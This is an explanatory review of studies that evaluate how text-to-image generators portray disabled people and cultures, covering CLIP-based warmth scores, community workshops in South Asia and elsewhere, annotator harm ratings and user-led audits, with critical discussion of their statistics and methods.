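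The two results may both be right, because they measure different things. The software classified each picture as negative or not, while the evaluators judged which of two was worse. If nearly all of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures were mildly gloomy and most of DALL-E 3's were very gloomy, Stable Diffusion XL would have more negative pictures, but evaluators would pick DALL-E 3's as worse more often. Tian and colleagues noticed that DALL-E 3 produced richer scenes, which can deepen the mood. They did not screen the evaluators for disability, so the results don't show how people with these conditions would judge the pictures. Their judgments might differ, since Mack and colleagues' interviewee with post-traumatic stress disorder had wanted more distress in hers.

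INCLUDE-BENCH has a more ambitious measure, based on the stereotype content model from social psychology. According to this model, people judge social groups by warmth (how friendly and trustworthy they seem) and competence. Studies often find that people consider disabled people warm but not very competent, although this varies by disability.

To score warmth, Lichtenberg and colleagues took the CLIP embeddings of texts with words such as "friendly" and averaged them, then did the same with words such as "cold". The difference between the averages gives a direction in CLIP's space that should run from cold to warm:

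warmth score = picture's embedding · (average warm text − average cold text)

The difference is first scaled to length 1. The dot then means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. A higher score means the picture lies further towards the warm texts. Competence is scored the same way, with words such as "confident" and "lazy".

The "mobility impaired", "disabled" and "impaired" pictures scored lowest on both warmth and competence. Showing the person doing something raised their competence scores the most. The low warmth scores are surprising because studies of people's attitudes usually find higher warmth, and because "smiling" was among the most common caption words in one of the two wheelchair clusters.

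Lichtenberg and colleagues point out that studies of implicit associations do find less warmth towards disabled people, and they suggest that survey answers may hide prejudice. They may be right, but this doesn't establish that the prejudice is in the pictures. CLIP was trained on captioned pictures made by people, so it could have learned the same associations. If wheelchairs often appeared with unhappy captions in its training data, a wheelchair could lower a picture's warmth score however friendly the person using it looked.

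CLIP's own stereotypes introduce a systematic error, so scoring more pictures won't remove it. The generators also aren't fully independent of CLIP, because one of the 17, Stable Diffusion 1.5, processes prompts with the text encoder of the same CLIP model that scores its pictures.

The wheelchair can't be the whole explanation, because the "impaired" pictures also scored low and few of them were in the wheelchair clusters. Many showed elderly men, so CLIP may have scored them lower because of their age, or their expressions may really have been colder. A direct test would use pairs of pictures that differ only in whether the person uses a wheelchair. If the picture with the wheelchair scored lower on warmth, the difference would have to come from CLIP's association with wheelchairs, because the person's expression would be the same in both. Another test would compare CLIP's scores with people's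 ratings of warmth.

Without such evidence, we can't assume the score measures warmth independently of CLIP's stereotypes. It could still be useful for comparing images with the same visible signs of disability, such as two generators' pictures of wheelchair users at work. Using it as a target would be risky because a developer might be able to improve the score by removing wheelchairs.

Another CLIP measure in the benchmark has the opposite problem. It scores how well a picture matches the words "photo of a disabled person" or the equivalent for another group, and the wheelchair clusters scored highest. Lichtenberg and colleagues take this as a sign that generators rely on the most recognisable features, but it also means a developer who kept only the best-matching pictures would end up with more wheelchairs.

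They acknowledge that their software has inherited biases and that no disabled people annotated the pictures, which they attribute to the project's scale. In Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026), by contrast, three disability organisations first defined good representation as groundwork for metrics.

### What the counts confirmed and left out

The table compares the main complaints from the qualitative research with the counts.

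| Complaint | What the counts found |
|---|---|
| Wheelchairs stand for disability in general | Confirmed across all 17 generators in INCLUDE-BENCH, though the word "impaired" produced far fewer |
| People look sad or pitiable | Mixed: Tevissen found mostly sad people, but "neutral" and "smiling" were common in the captions of INCLUDE-BENCH's wheelchair clusters |
| Superhero, bionic or exaggerated imagery | Not counted |
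| Medical settings and suggestions of death | Concept2Concept found hospital beds for "a chronic illness"; INCLUDE-BENCH cropped out most of the surroundings |
| Equipment drawn or used wrongly | INCLUDE-BENCH found many blindfolds on blind people but did not check whether wheelchairs or hearing aids were accurate |
| Little variety in age, race and gender | Confirmed, with ratios for specific combinations |

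Besides confirming earlier findings, the counts showed a difference by gender in pictures of wheelchair users. One of INCLUDE-BENCH's wheelchair clusters consisted mainly of elderly men in public places, and the other of elderly women, often at home. Twenty-five people looking at a limited number of pictures could have suspected this pattern but would have struggled to establish it across 17 generators. Counts can also show how the setting in a prompt affects which disabilities appear. In a 2025 psychology thesis, Ertman made 50 DALL-E 3 pictures per prompt and found that the range of disabilities shown narrowed when the prompt placed people in healthcare.

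INCLUDE-BENCH's largest omission is cognitive and intellectual disabilities, which it excludes because they are less visible. According to figures Lichtenberg and colleagues quote, cognitive disabilities are the most common kind among American adults, at 13.8%, compared with 12.2% for mobility impairments. By contrast, Concept2Concept's prompts included bipolar disorder and chronic illness, and Mack and colleagues used prompts about autism, schizophrenia and Down syndrome.

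Autism's invisibility is a good reason not to ask a model judge whether someone in a picture is autistic, which was the problem with some of the disability triplets in IMPLICIT-Bench. It is a weaker reason to omit autism from the appearance ratio, because the prompt already specifies that the person is autistic and the software only has to label the age, gender and race of whoever appears. Mack and colleagues mention a TikTok user who noticed that Midjourney overwhelmingly drew autistic people as white men. Lichtenberg and colleagues could have tested that observation with their existing formula.

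### Whether hand-picked pictures are enough

Abdel Magid and colleagues accept that qualitative studies play a critical role in exposing bias, but they object that there are too many possible prompts and pictures for individual cases to give a systematic account of how a generator behaves. Participants may remember the worst pictures, and researchers may choose prompts they expect to produce problematic ones.

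The objection is right about frequencies. Suppose a generator draws an unusable wheelchair in 5% of pictures. The chance that a focus group looking at 50 random pictures sees at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The group would therefore probably discover the fault but couldn't say how common it is. If three of the 50 pictures had it, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 17%. The group would also have little basis for saying one generator was worse than another.

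But the focus groups mainly described what is wrong with the pictures, and those findings don't depend on how often the errors appear. A wheelchair nobody could use is a mistake even if it appears only once. Abdel Magid and colleagues based their wheelchair count on a complaint from the focus groups in Mack's study.

Large counts also depend on prompts that someone has to choose by hand. Abdel Magid and colleagues used six for disability. INCLUDE-BENCH has 352, but they contain only seven terms for disability. Its results for "disabled" and "impaired" show how much one word can matter. Generating more pictures from the same prompts would not show how the output changes when people describe themselves differently. Bennett and colleagues grouped the terms their participants used into categories, partly so that future large-scale evaluations could use more authentic prompts.

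## Cultural representation: workshops in South Asia and a scored method across 19 countries

Disabled people's main complaint was that generators reduce disability to a wheelchair, which software could count. Complaints about how pictures portray a culture are often harder to count. A festival scene can contain plausible clothes, food and buildings and still look wrong to the people who celebrate it. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) argue that most metrics miss such failures because they record what is visible in a picture and not what it signals. They call this kind of evaluation "thin" and want "thick" evaluations to complement it.

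### A twitch and a wink

The terms "thin description" and "thick description" come from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle and became widely known through the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's essay *Thick Description* (1973). Ryle imagines three boys who each quickly close one eye. The first has a twitch, the second is winking at a friend as a secret signal, and the third is mocking the wink to amuse his friends. The three movements would look identical on film. A thin description covers only the movement of the eyelid, while a thick description explains what the movement communicates, to whom and by which shared code. Geertz saw thick description as the core of ethnography, the close study of how a group lives.

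At Qadri and colleagues' workshop in Pakistan, one participant objected that everyone in the pictures had a beard, although many Pakistanis, including another man in the room, did not. Participants felt that the beards evoked a Western stereotype. Software could likewise have counted the men with beards, but it could not have measured what the beards suggested about Pakistan.

Descombes (2002) points out in *A confusion of tongues* that Ryle and Geertz meant slightly different things by "thick description". For Ryle, a thick description is a thin one with more information added. Geertz thought that anthropologists never have a thin description to start from, only competing interpretations. On Ryle's view, an auditor can count beards first and ask later what they signal, whereas Geertz would say the auditor is already interpreting when choosing a label such as "traditional dress". Qadri and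 colleagues are closer to Ryle in practice, since they leave some questions to thin methods.

### Pictures from the participants' own prompts

The study had 37 participants: 15 from India, 11 from Pakistan and 11 from Sri Lanka. Each wrote prompts that combined part of their identity with a local landmark or event. One participant asked for a picture of Punjabi women outside a well-known mosque in Lahore. A researcher generated the pictures, and the participants commented individually on whether each one was a good representation of their cultural experience. Qadri and colleagues deliberately did not define "good" or "representation".

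The participants then met in four-hour workshops, in person in Pakistan and Sri Lanka and online in India. They discussed the pictures and tried to improve them by rewording prompts. The researchers coded the comments and transcripts and found that people had judged the pictures on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Does a real object look the way it does in life? | Participants could not get a correct picture of Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower |
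| Missingness | Do the pictures leave out things people would expect? | No beaches, post offices or railway stations in pictures of Sri Lanka |
| Specificity | Do they show this group, or a neighbouring or more dominant one? | Long dresses and hijabs that looked Arab to a Pakistani participant |
| Coherence | Do the elements belong together, and would people behave like this? | Tamil clothes and Chinese-looking lanterns at Sinhalese new year; boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship |
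| Connotation | What do the pictures suggest about the group? | Pakistani women in traditional clothes only, which some participants thought made the country look backward |

The later dimensions require more local knowledge. Anyone with a photograph of the Lotus Tower can check whether a generated image shows it correctly. But one participant said that women wearing jewellery in a picture of a press club looked as if they had come for a picnic, and to notice this she had to know that women go there to protest. Some participants sensed that a picture was wrong but could only say that it had "a vibe". Such unspoken knowledge is a good reason to involve insiders, but it also makes their judgements hard to check or pass on to another rater.

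The five dimensions describe what people noticed but not how often, because Qadri and colleagues used a form of thematic analysis that is not meant to count responses. A theme can therefore be based on comments from only a few people. For example, both Pakistani quotations about connotation come from the same young man.

Some thick judgements also rest on factual claims that a thin method could test. A participant from Punjab rejected pictures of women with covered heads as outdated, saying that even village women no longer cover theirs. A survey could check whether that is true.

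### When skin tone is the wrong category

Many diversity metrics use software to classify skin tone. Qadri and colleagues object that this treats skin tone as a stand-in for race, and race as the main social division everywhere. Their participants paid attention to differences in region, religion and language, such as those between Tamil and Sinhalese clothing. A set of pictures could include every skin tone on a scale and still show only one region or religion.

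The evidence on skin tone is indirect, because the reported workshop findings do not discuss it. Skin tone can also matter in South Asia because people there may face discrimination for having darker skin. An auditor studying that discrimination would need to measure skin tone, but not as a proxy for race.

A participant from Kashmir gave a clearer example of a category that works in one place but not in another. She had asked for pictures of a Kashmiri woman. Muslims are a minority in India as a whole, so pictures of women in hijabs can add to the diversity of a set of Indian women. In Kashmir, Muslims are the majority, and she also wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and women who are not Muslim. If ten pictures of "a Kashmiri woman" all showed hijabs, a metric that rewards pictures of India's religious minorities would give the set its highest score, even though the set would have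 none of the variety she wanted.

### What thin description is good for

Qadri and colleagues would keep thin evaluation. They consider it suitable for assessing incorrectness, because a picture of the Lotus Tower, for example, can be compared with the one real tower. They quote the anthropologist John Jackson, who considers thin description a necessary starting point but "not nearly enough all by itself". They accept that thick evaluation takes time and is hard to scale, and leave future research to test which dimensions suit which method.

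The workshop material suggests a larger role for counting than the researchers give it. One participant complained that every man had a beard and asked for one in four pictures of Pakistani women to show "a woman from a modern society", which is a request for a proportion. Counting matters even more for missingness, because a single picture of Sri Lanka need not include a beach, and the problem appears only across many pictures. Once participants have said that beaches, beards and clothes matter, a count can show whether a generator has improved.

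### Collecting scores and reasons together

Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, collected both from the same people. They had originally planned a benchmark based on a long list of cultural elements, such as food, clothing and festivals. In spring 2025 they presented the list to 34 people in three online workshops. The participants extended it, but those with expertise in cultural studies warned against turning it into a universal test, and one said the researchers should "go back to the communities". Kiden and colleagues dropped the benchmark and designed a six-step procedure for small groups:

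1. Each evaluator writes a short statement about their age, background and membership of the culture.
2. The organisers choose fixed prompts, such as "Generate an image of a birthday party in [country]".
3. The evaluators write down what they expect the pictures to include or avoid.
4. Someone generates at least three pictures per prompt.
5. The evaluators score each picture and note which expectations it met, and why.
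6. The group discusses the results.

On the score sheet, evaluators choose one of five answers, from "yes" to "no", for whether the picture matches the prompt, reflects real life and is coherent. They then say whether it contains stereotypes or demeaning connotations and, if so, which ones. Finally, they rate their satisfaction on a five-point scale and choose one of five faces to show their emotional reaction. Writing down expectations before seeing the picture is a useful safeguard, because people may misremember them afterwards.

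The whole project involved 59 people from 19 countries, but the scores come from only eight: Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. With 13 prompts and three pictures per prompt for each country, Google's Gemini app produced

13 × 8 × 3 = 312 pictures

Each country's group had two outside evaluators and at least one member of the research team. Overall, the evaluators saw stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures and demeaning connotations in about half of those.

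These figures depend partly on the prompts, because four of the 13 asked for something "typical" or "traditional". Kiden and colleagues also suspect that Gemini reused earlier results, because it returned very similar pictures for similar prompts within a short time. If the three pictures for each prompt were near-copies, the 312 pictures would contain little more information than 104.

### Where the groups agreed and split

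The Swiss group found stereotypes in all of its pictures but considered none of them demeaning, so a count of stereotypes alone would have made Switzerland look like one of the worst cases. The group said that Switzerland promotes the same idealised image of itself, partly to attract visitors. The Ugandan group considered 60% of its pictures demeaning. It had asked for pictures of the capital, Kampala, as well as the country, but saw only rural areas and poorer people, and one member feared that such pictures would put visitors off.

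The scores could also mislead about a single group. Irish evaluators gave the family pictures fairly positive emotional ratings, possibly because the pictures had made them laugh. In the discussion, however, they objected that many of the families had alcoholic drinks, and one complained that everybody must think the Irish do nothing but drink.

Agreement within groups varied widely. The table shows the average Krippendorff's alpha across the seven rating questions for five of the groups. The other three had averages between 0.19 and 0.36.

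| Group | Average alpha | Likely reason, according to Kiden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 0.53 | All were women in the same age range |
| Ireland | 0.42 | All were women in the same age range |
| Switzerland | 0.29 | German- and French-speaking Swiss differed on coherence |
| South Korea | 0.01 | The youngest evaluator objected to features the others accepted |
| Nigeria | −0.06 | The only woman, who was also the only one still living there, disagreed with two men |

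The Swiss average is too high. Every Swiss evaluator saw a stereotype in every picture and nothing demeaning in any, and Kiden and colleagues report an alpha of 1 for both questions. But when all answers to a question are identical, the observed and expected disagreement are both zero, so alpha is undefined. Without those two questions, the average for the remaining five is 0.01.

Some of this disagreement arose because evaluators recognised different things in the same picture. One picture of "a person in Switzerland" showed Bavarian lederhosen. The group's only German-speaking Swiss recognised that the costume was from another country and gave the picture the lowest score for coherence, while the two French-speaking evaluators gave it a 4 and a 5.

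The explanations for South Korea and Nigeria are less secure, because in a group of three, someone who disagrees with the other two will always differ from them in some other way too. The Nigerian woman differed from the men in both gender and place of residence. The South Korean who found a picture demeaning for its stereotyped "double eyelids" was younger than the other two, but she also belonged to the research team, so she may have been looking harder for harm.

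High agreement isn't necessarily a good sign either, because the two groups that agreed most were also the most homogeneous. A researcher could raise alpha just by recruiting similar people. Low agreement is common in other research too. For *Culture in Action* (2025), two people from each country rated how well pictures of social activities fitted their culture. Their agreement averaged 0.28 in Global North countries and 0.35 in Global South countries.

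### What people said about numbers

When Kiden and colleagues asked the workshop participants how to measure cultural sensitivity, they suggested ratings, rankings, percentages and checks of historical accuracy. But they thought some aspects of culture could not be quantified. A Swiss participant found the generated pictures "kind of off" but couldn't describe why. Others worried that someone could rig an assessment by relying on numbers that don't reflect how a community feels.

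Scores may be more acceptable when the people giving them can explain them. A Sri Lankan participant in Qadri and colleagues' study gave a picture "two out of five" because the mother looked European and a boy seemed to be wearing a sari. A developer can learn what to fix from the explanation and get some idea of how much the problems matter from the score.

Some failures are hard to capture with a score. A participant from Myanmar said he had tried almost every AI platform and never got a picture that looked Rohingya. If such a picture scored 1, its score would be the same as that of a badly drawn Swiss breakfast, although the Swiss user might get a better picture by trying again.

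### Which pictures look like "a person"

A third design compares people's expectations with a measure computed from the pictures. In *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to make 50 pictures from the prompt "a front-facing photo of a person". Each of 133 online workers chose 20 and arranged them in a diamond, with the picture closest to their expectations at the top and the furthest at the bottom.

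The researchers also calculated each picture's average cosine similarity to the other 49, on a scale from 0 (very different) to 1 (identical). A picture with a high average is typical of what the generator draws.

The workers' expectations differed from the typical output. The picture they most often placed in the top two rows ranked only 40th for similarity. Four of the five most typical pictures appeared in just 31 to 39 diamonds each. If the workers had chosen at random, each picture would have appeared in about

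133 × 20 / 50 ≈ 53 diamonds

The other highly typical picture appeared in 74, and 39 people put it at the very bottom. Only 14 people put the favourite at the very top. The workers therefore agreed more about who did not match their idea of "a person" than about who did.

The similarity score compares the pictures only with one another, so it can't show how well they fit the prompt. Ghosh and colleagues nonetheless treat it as a sign of which picture the generator associates most closely with the prompt. The paper also describes the most and least popular pictures without reporting a correlation across all 50. The workers weren't globally representative, since 34 came from Mexico and only eight from Asia.

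The diamonds don't show why people made their choices, so the researchers also interviewed 14 Stable Diffusion users. Each ranked pictures for two prompts that matched their own gender or nationality. A British woman expected "a person from the UK" to produce a mix of men and women, but saw mostly men. A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody he identified with in either set of pictures.

Ghosh and colleagues used similarity scores to check some of these remarks, with mixed success. A non-binary interviewee said the pictures of non-binary people looked like "women-lite". The scores support this remark, ranging from 0.64 to 0.78 when those pictures were compared with pictures of women and from 0.38 to 0.46 when compared with pictures of men.

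A Venezuelan interviewee said that the women in her pictures all had the same nose. The researchers say the similarity scores within that set, 0.62 to 0.79, confirm this. But the scores for "a person" were higher, at 0.67 to 0.83, so the pictures of Venezuelan women were slightly more varied by this measure. She may still have been right about the noses, because a comparison of whole pictures could easily miss that detail.

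Absence from a set of 50 can also mean different things. A city dweller from India accepted that most of the people in his pictures would look rural, but he had expected to see someone like himself in one or two. If even 10% of the generator's pictures showed urban people, the chance of seeing none in 50 would be

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

His complaint is therefore good evidence of a skew. A woman from an Indigenous community in Bangladesh was also disappointed to find nobody like herself. If her community made up 1% of the population, a proportional generator would leave it out of a set of 50 about 61% of the time. Her experience is therefore weaker evidence of a skew, but it is a good reason to ask whether proportional representation is enough for small groups.

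### Who speaks for a culture

None of the three studies presents its participants as representative of their countries. Ghosh and colleagues, who criticise Stable Diffusion for homogenisation, say that treating interviewees as spokespeople would repeat it and burden them unfairly. Qadri and colleagues say their findings may not generalise to other places.

Readers can easily forget such warnings and cite a workshop as the opinion of "Pakistanis" or "Indians". Of Qadri and colleagues' 37 participants, 30 were under 35 and 31 had an undergraduate or postgraduate education. Older or less educated people might care less about looking modern, or object to different things. Interests also matter. One Pakistani participant expected officials and ambassadors to want "whitewashed" pictures of the country, while she wanted stray cats and electricity poles.

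Insiders also know only part of their own culture. In the Pakistani workshop, two participants from the north described quite different ways of celebrating Nauroz, a holiday that a third participant had never heard of in Lahore or Karachi. So although matching raters to pictures by nationality is better than using outsiders, it may still be too coarse, as the lederhosen example showed. Using a single community representative as the rater is riskier, because nobody else is there to notice what that person misses.

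### When members disagree

Researchers often average conflicting scores, but the average can hide why evaluators disagreed. The three coherence scores for the lederhosen average 3.3, which suggests a mediocre picture. However, one evaluator had recognised a mistake, and the other two might have agreed after hearing about it. Qadri and colleagues found discussion useful for filling such gaps in knowledge.

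Participants in Pakistan debated whether pictures of their cities should look clean or include the electricity poles. Discussion may not settle such a disagreement, because it is about what a picture ought to show, and facts about the poles cannot decide that.

Judging pictures as a set can sometimes reduce the conflict. One Pakistani woman thought pictures should reflect the way most women dress, and a man wanted at least one picture in four to show a modern woman. The same four pictures might satisfy them both. If people still disagree, researchers should report each position and how many people hold it, because an average may not match anyone's view. The Nigerian group's reported figure of 3%, for example, would result if one of three evaluators found 9% of the pictures demeaning and the other two found none.

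Discussion can also change how people judge. A Sri Lankan participant said that after a group discussion everyone would have "a more keen eye" the next time. Their judgements may improve, but they are no longer independent, and a persuasive speaker could have shifted them. To account for this, researchers can collect individual judgements before the discussion and record which ones change.

### Comparing two models

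Self-written prompts make the test more like real use, but they also make the results hard to generalize. Participants in Qadri and colleagues' study each judged pictures generated from their own prompts, so a harsh comment could reflect the person, the prompt or the generator. The paper doesn't name the generator, so others can't check whether a newer version does better.

The dimensions may transfer better than the individual complaints. In Kiden and colleagues' study, Mexican evaluators saw Day of the Dead decorations in everyday scenes, and Kazakh evaluators saw Uzbek and Russian elements in an outfit meant to be Kazakh. These complaints fit the dimensions of coherence and specificity. This support is not fully independent, because Kiden and colleagues knew the earlier study and asked about coherence directly.

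The scores can't show which generator is best, because the study tested only Gemini. They are also weak evidence about which country Gemini portrays worst, because each group saw different pictures and applied its own standards. To compare two models, a developer should keep the people and prompts the same. Each participant could write a prompt, look at a set of pictures from each model without knowing which model made which set, and choose the better set.

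*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) describes a similar layout for comparing successive edits of a picture. Raters see only pictures of their own country, with four versions side by side. They score each from 1 to 5 for image quality and cultural representation, then pick the best and the worst.

Suppose 37 participants make one choice each, and 26 prefer model A. If people had no preference between the models, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. This would give the developer fairly good evidence that these participants prefer A for the kinds of prompts they write.

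The participants' reasons would still matter. Model A might win because it draws landmarks correctly, even though model B less often makes the country look poor. The vote of 26 to 11 would then reflect how participants weighed inaccurate landmarks against demeaning street scenes, but only their explanations would reveal that judgment.

Repeating this for every new model would mean bringing people back each time, unless the developer can write their judgements down as rules. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, tried writing such rules with blind and low-vision people in the UK and residents of two Indian states. They focused on specific objects, such as a guide cane and a Keralan snake boat. People can more easily describe how a boat should look than explain why a whole scene has the wrong "vibe".

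## What annotators and users write when asked whether an image is harmful

Safety checks of image generators often give annotators a short list of harms, such as violence, and ask which of them a picture contains. Someone whose objection isn't on the list has to pick the nearest category or none. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had the same people choose from a list and write comments, so they could compare labels with reasons directly. Kiden and colleagues had also collected scores and reasons together, but from only a few people per country, whereas each picture in *Just a strange pic* received about 32 ratings.

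### Labels and comments from the same people

The 1,000 pictures, each shown with its prompt, came from a public contest in which people submitted AI images they considered harmful. The 637 annotators, recruited online in the US and UK, were spread evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each rated about 50 pictures by answering four questions:

1. How harmful or offensive do you find this image, on a five-point scale?
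2. How harmful or offensive would other people find it?
3. Why might it be harmful? The options were violent content, sexual content, stereotyping or hatred of a group, other harmful content, "did not understand" and "not harmful".
4. Do you have other comments, including anything your earlier answers did not cover?

When choosing the 1,000 pictures, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues favoured those on which the contest's submitter and five raters trained in safety policy had disagreed, as they explain in *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a companion paper on the same data. In 366 cases, only the submitter had called the picture unsafe. The results, like those from IMPLICIT-Bench, are therefore not rates for ordinary use.

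Annotators added a comment to 16.8% of their ratings, 5,372 comments in all. A third of the annotators never commented, while 90 of them (14%) wrote more than 20 comments each, together accounting for at least 1,890 comments, or 35% of the total.

Wang and colleagues read the comments on the pictures, starting with the most-commented pictures, and grouped the comments into themes. The published version of the paper calls this reflexive thematic analysis, which the team did without writing a codebook. As in Qadri and colleagues' workshops, the themes don't show how common each reason was. The team also counted emotion words and had GPT-4o label the moral reasoning.

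### What the labels showed

A majority of the policy raters called 24% of the pictures unsafe, and two automatic safety classifiers flagged 25% and 34%. The rater majority and both classifiers all judged 307 of the 450 pictures chosen for possible bias (68%) safe, compared with 38% of the sexual pictures and 35% of the violent ones. The 637 annotators considered many of the bias pictures harmful. Finding these cases required different raters but no new category, because stereotyping was already on the list.

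The annotators also disagreed with one another. Their agreement was only 0.24, partly because the researchers had selected disputed pictures.

The two harm scales revealed something a single scale would have missed. About 79% of annotators gave a higher average score for harm to others than for harm to themselves. On a scale from 0 to 4, the averages were:

| Annotators | Harm to self | Harm to others |
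|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |

The gap was smaller for women than for men, and smallest for Black annotators. To test whether these differences arise because people react more strongly to pictures of their own group, Wang and colleagues removed the 350 pictures with sexual or gender-related content. The difference between women and men hardly changed. Removing the pictures about race and nationality had just as little effect on the difference between White and other annotators.

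The paper also states that annotators were more consistent about harm to themselves than about harm to others, but the agreement score it reports is lower for self (0.568) than for others (0.658).

### What the comments added

In comments, some annotators specified whom they meant by "others", such as women who had experienced harassment at work or people who had witnessed the September 11 attacks. A score for "others" doesn't record this information. The table lists it and three other subjects that annotators raised, along with where the form could have recorded each.

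| Subject of the comments | Where the form could record it |
|---|---|
| Risk to people with a particular experience | The score for others, without identifying them |
| Fear, sadness or disgust | The harm scores, if the annotator considered the feeling a harm |
| Distorted faces and bodies | "Other harmful content" or "did not understand" |
| An offensive prompt that led to a harmless picture | Nowhere, because the questions were about the image |

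Fear was the emotion annotators mentioned most often, 233 times. Nearly half of those mentions were about pictures the annotator had labelled violent, but the next largest group was about pictures labelled "not harmful". Annotators can therefore find a picture distressing and still label it not harmful, and they may be right to do so. One annotator described a picture of emaciated people as "more sad than harmful", and adding sadness to the list of harms would override that distinction.

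Annotators reacted differently to distortions in the images. One took a misshapen face as a sign of pain, while another wrote that a different distorted face did no harm. Wang and colleagues present these remarks as unprompted, saying the task had no instructions about image quality. But Rastogi and colleagues describe a tutorial that covered image-quality problems as well as types of harm, so annotators had some reason to mention distortions.

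GPT-4o found moral reasoning in 24.4% of the annotators' comments and 7% of the prompts. It sorted this reasoning into six types, including care (protecting others from harm), equality and purity (avoiding contamination or degradation). Comments that expressed any of these three tended to accompany higher harm scores. The result for purity is doubtful because when Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on Reddit posts labelled by trained people, 69% of its "purity" labels were wrong and it missed 80% of the posts about purity. They could not check its accuracy on the annotators' comments.

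When annotators give a moral reason for calling an image harmful, they may be explaining a label already on the list rather than identifying a missing category. Someone who objects on grounds of equality can usually tick the box for stereotyping, and many objections about purity concerned nudity.

### One picture in both records

One picture showed a sleeping man with something red on him, which the prompt described as paint. Of the 35 labels it received, 28 were for violent content, 4 for "not harmful", 2 for other harm and 1 for stereotyping. An auditor who saw only these numbers would record the picture as violent.

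The comments contain at least three judgements. One annotator saw a man covered in blood. Another found the picture scary for anyone who didn't know it was paint. A third pointed out that the description said paint, so whether the picture was violent depended on the context. The paper lists the labels and comments separately, so readers can't tell which label each annotator chose.

The list of harms has no obvious gap here, since "violent" covers what people feared. But the label doesn't record that some annotators considered the picture harmful only if viewers saw it without the prompt. This matters to a developer because people often share generated pictures without the prompt. An auditor could test whether the prompt changes judgments of harm by showing the picture with the prompt to half the annotators and without it to the rest. Annotators in the study always saw both, and Rastogi and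 colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the two.

### Guiding ordinary users through an audit

Annotators judge pictures someone else has chosen, but *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a website where ordinary users choose the prompts themselves. Users can compare the pictures from two prompts side by side, go back to earlier results, and see which subjects other users have examined. The site also offers 50 worked examples from expert audits, each with an explanation of the harm.

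Users who find a problem answer three main questions in a report: what they noticed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the pictures would look like if someone fixed the problem. They also tag the type of harm and the group affected, and can indicate that the issue concerns their own identity or people they know. Other users can then discuss the report on a forum.

Deng and colleagues tried the site with 45 students at an American university. After a ten-minute introduction to bias in image generators, the students audited Stable Diffusion for 40 minutes. They could then continue on the forum for three weeks, and 17 of them posted 62 comments.

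The students wrote 164 reports, and 74% of these compared prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those of "Indian people", which were visibly better in quality. But students spent 83% of their time on the comparison page and there was no control group, so the 74% doesn't show that comparing prompts is more productive than looking at one.

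Maldaner, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE*, tried a similar idea with five people, who saw pictures from one model and then from four. For the prompt "an intern working in the city of Pittsburgh", one participant noticed only when shown pictures from all four models that darker-skinned interns wore construction clothes and lighter-skinned ones wore office clothes. This is suggestive at most, because participants had also had more time and seen more pictures by then.

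The WeAudit students could choose their own prompts but mostly stayed with familiar subjects. Race and gender made up 69% of their tags for affected groups, and stereotyping and erasure 80% of their tags for types of harm. The published audits that Wan and colleagues reviewed also concentrated on gender. Some students did respond when shown which subjects had been neglected, including one who looked for harms to disabled people because few others had.

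### What practitioners could use

Deng and colleagues showed the reports to ten people who evaluate generative AI in industry, mostly at large American companies. These practitioners valued the answers about why a picture was harmful and to whom, which preference ratings don't give them. One said the tick-box for personal relevance would help a team decide how much weight to give a report, without collecting detailed demographic data.

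They also found the forum useful. They learned more from explanations of disagreement than from a majority vote, and several would prioritize reports that surprised other users, partly because a surprising failure might attract attention on social media. Deng and colleagues object that this puts the company's reputation ahead of the people affected. It could also give low priority to harms that surprise nobody because their targets have long been used to them.

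Other features of the reports made them hard to act on:

- Dozens were unclear, perhaps because the form didn't ask who would use the picture and for what.
- Users could not rate severity, which some practitioners wanted for setting priorities.
- Practitioners expected large numbers of open-ended answers to be difficult to analyse without new tools.
- A vote on which reports are valid might overrule minorities.

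Deng and colleagues had 84 online workers check reports of harm, and on average about 80% of them could understand why the reporter saw harm. In a few cases, the whole research team understood a report but most of the workers did not. The researchers suspect that these reporters belonged to groups with few members among the workers.

These interviews show that practitioners considered the reports useful, but not that they can use them. The reports concerned Stable Diffusion, not the practitioners' own products, and nobody changed a model in response.

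### Reasons given afterwards

Annotators in the study by Wang and colleagues scored a picture, ticked a reason and then wrote a comment. Someone who gave a high score out of vague unease might have looked for a respectable reason afterwards. The comment would then show what the annotator considers a good objection, but not what produced the score.

The form also encouraged people to mention what the categories had left out, which partly explains the large number of such remarks. Some of the best evidence may be missing from the analysis. According to Rastogi and colleagues, anyone who ticked "other harmful content" had to explain it in a text box. Yet Wang and colleagues report comments on only about 13% of the pictures given that label, so the required explanations may have been stored separately.

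Teaching people to look for bias can also change what they report. In the WeAudit study, students who viewed more worked examples filed more reports per prompt they tried (correlation 0.77). The examples may have helped them notice real harms, or keener students may have both viewed more examples and filed more reports. One student clearly copied an example, reporting on professional and unprofessional headshots immediately after looking at a comparison of "professional" and "unprofessional" hairstyles. Four months later, 15 of the 17 students who answered a follow-up survey said the session had changed their awareness of bias, so a second audit by the same people might find more harm in identical pictures.

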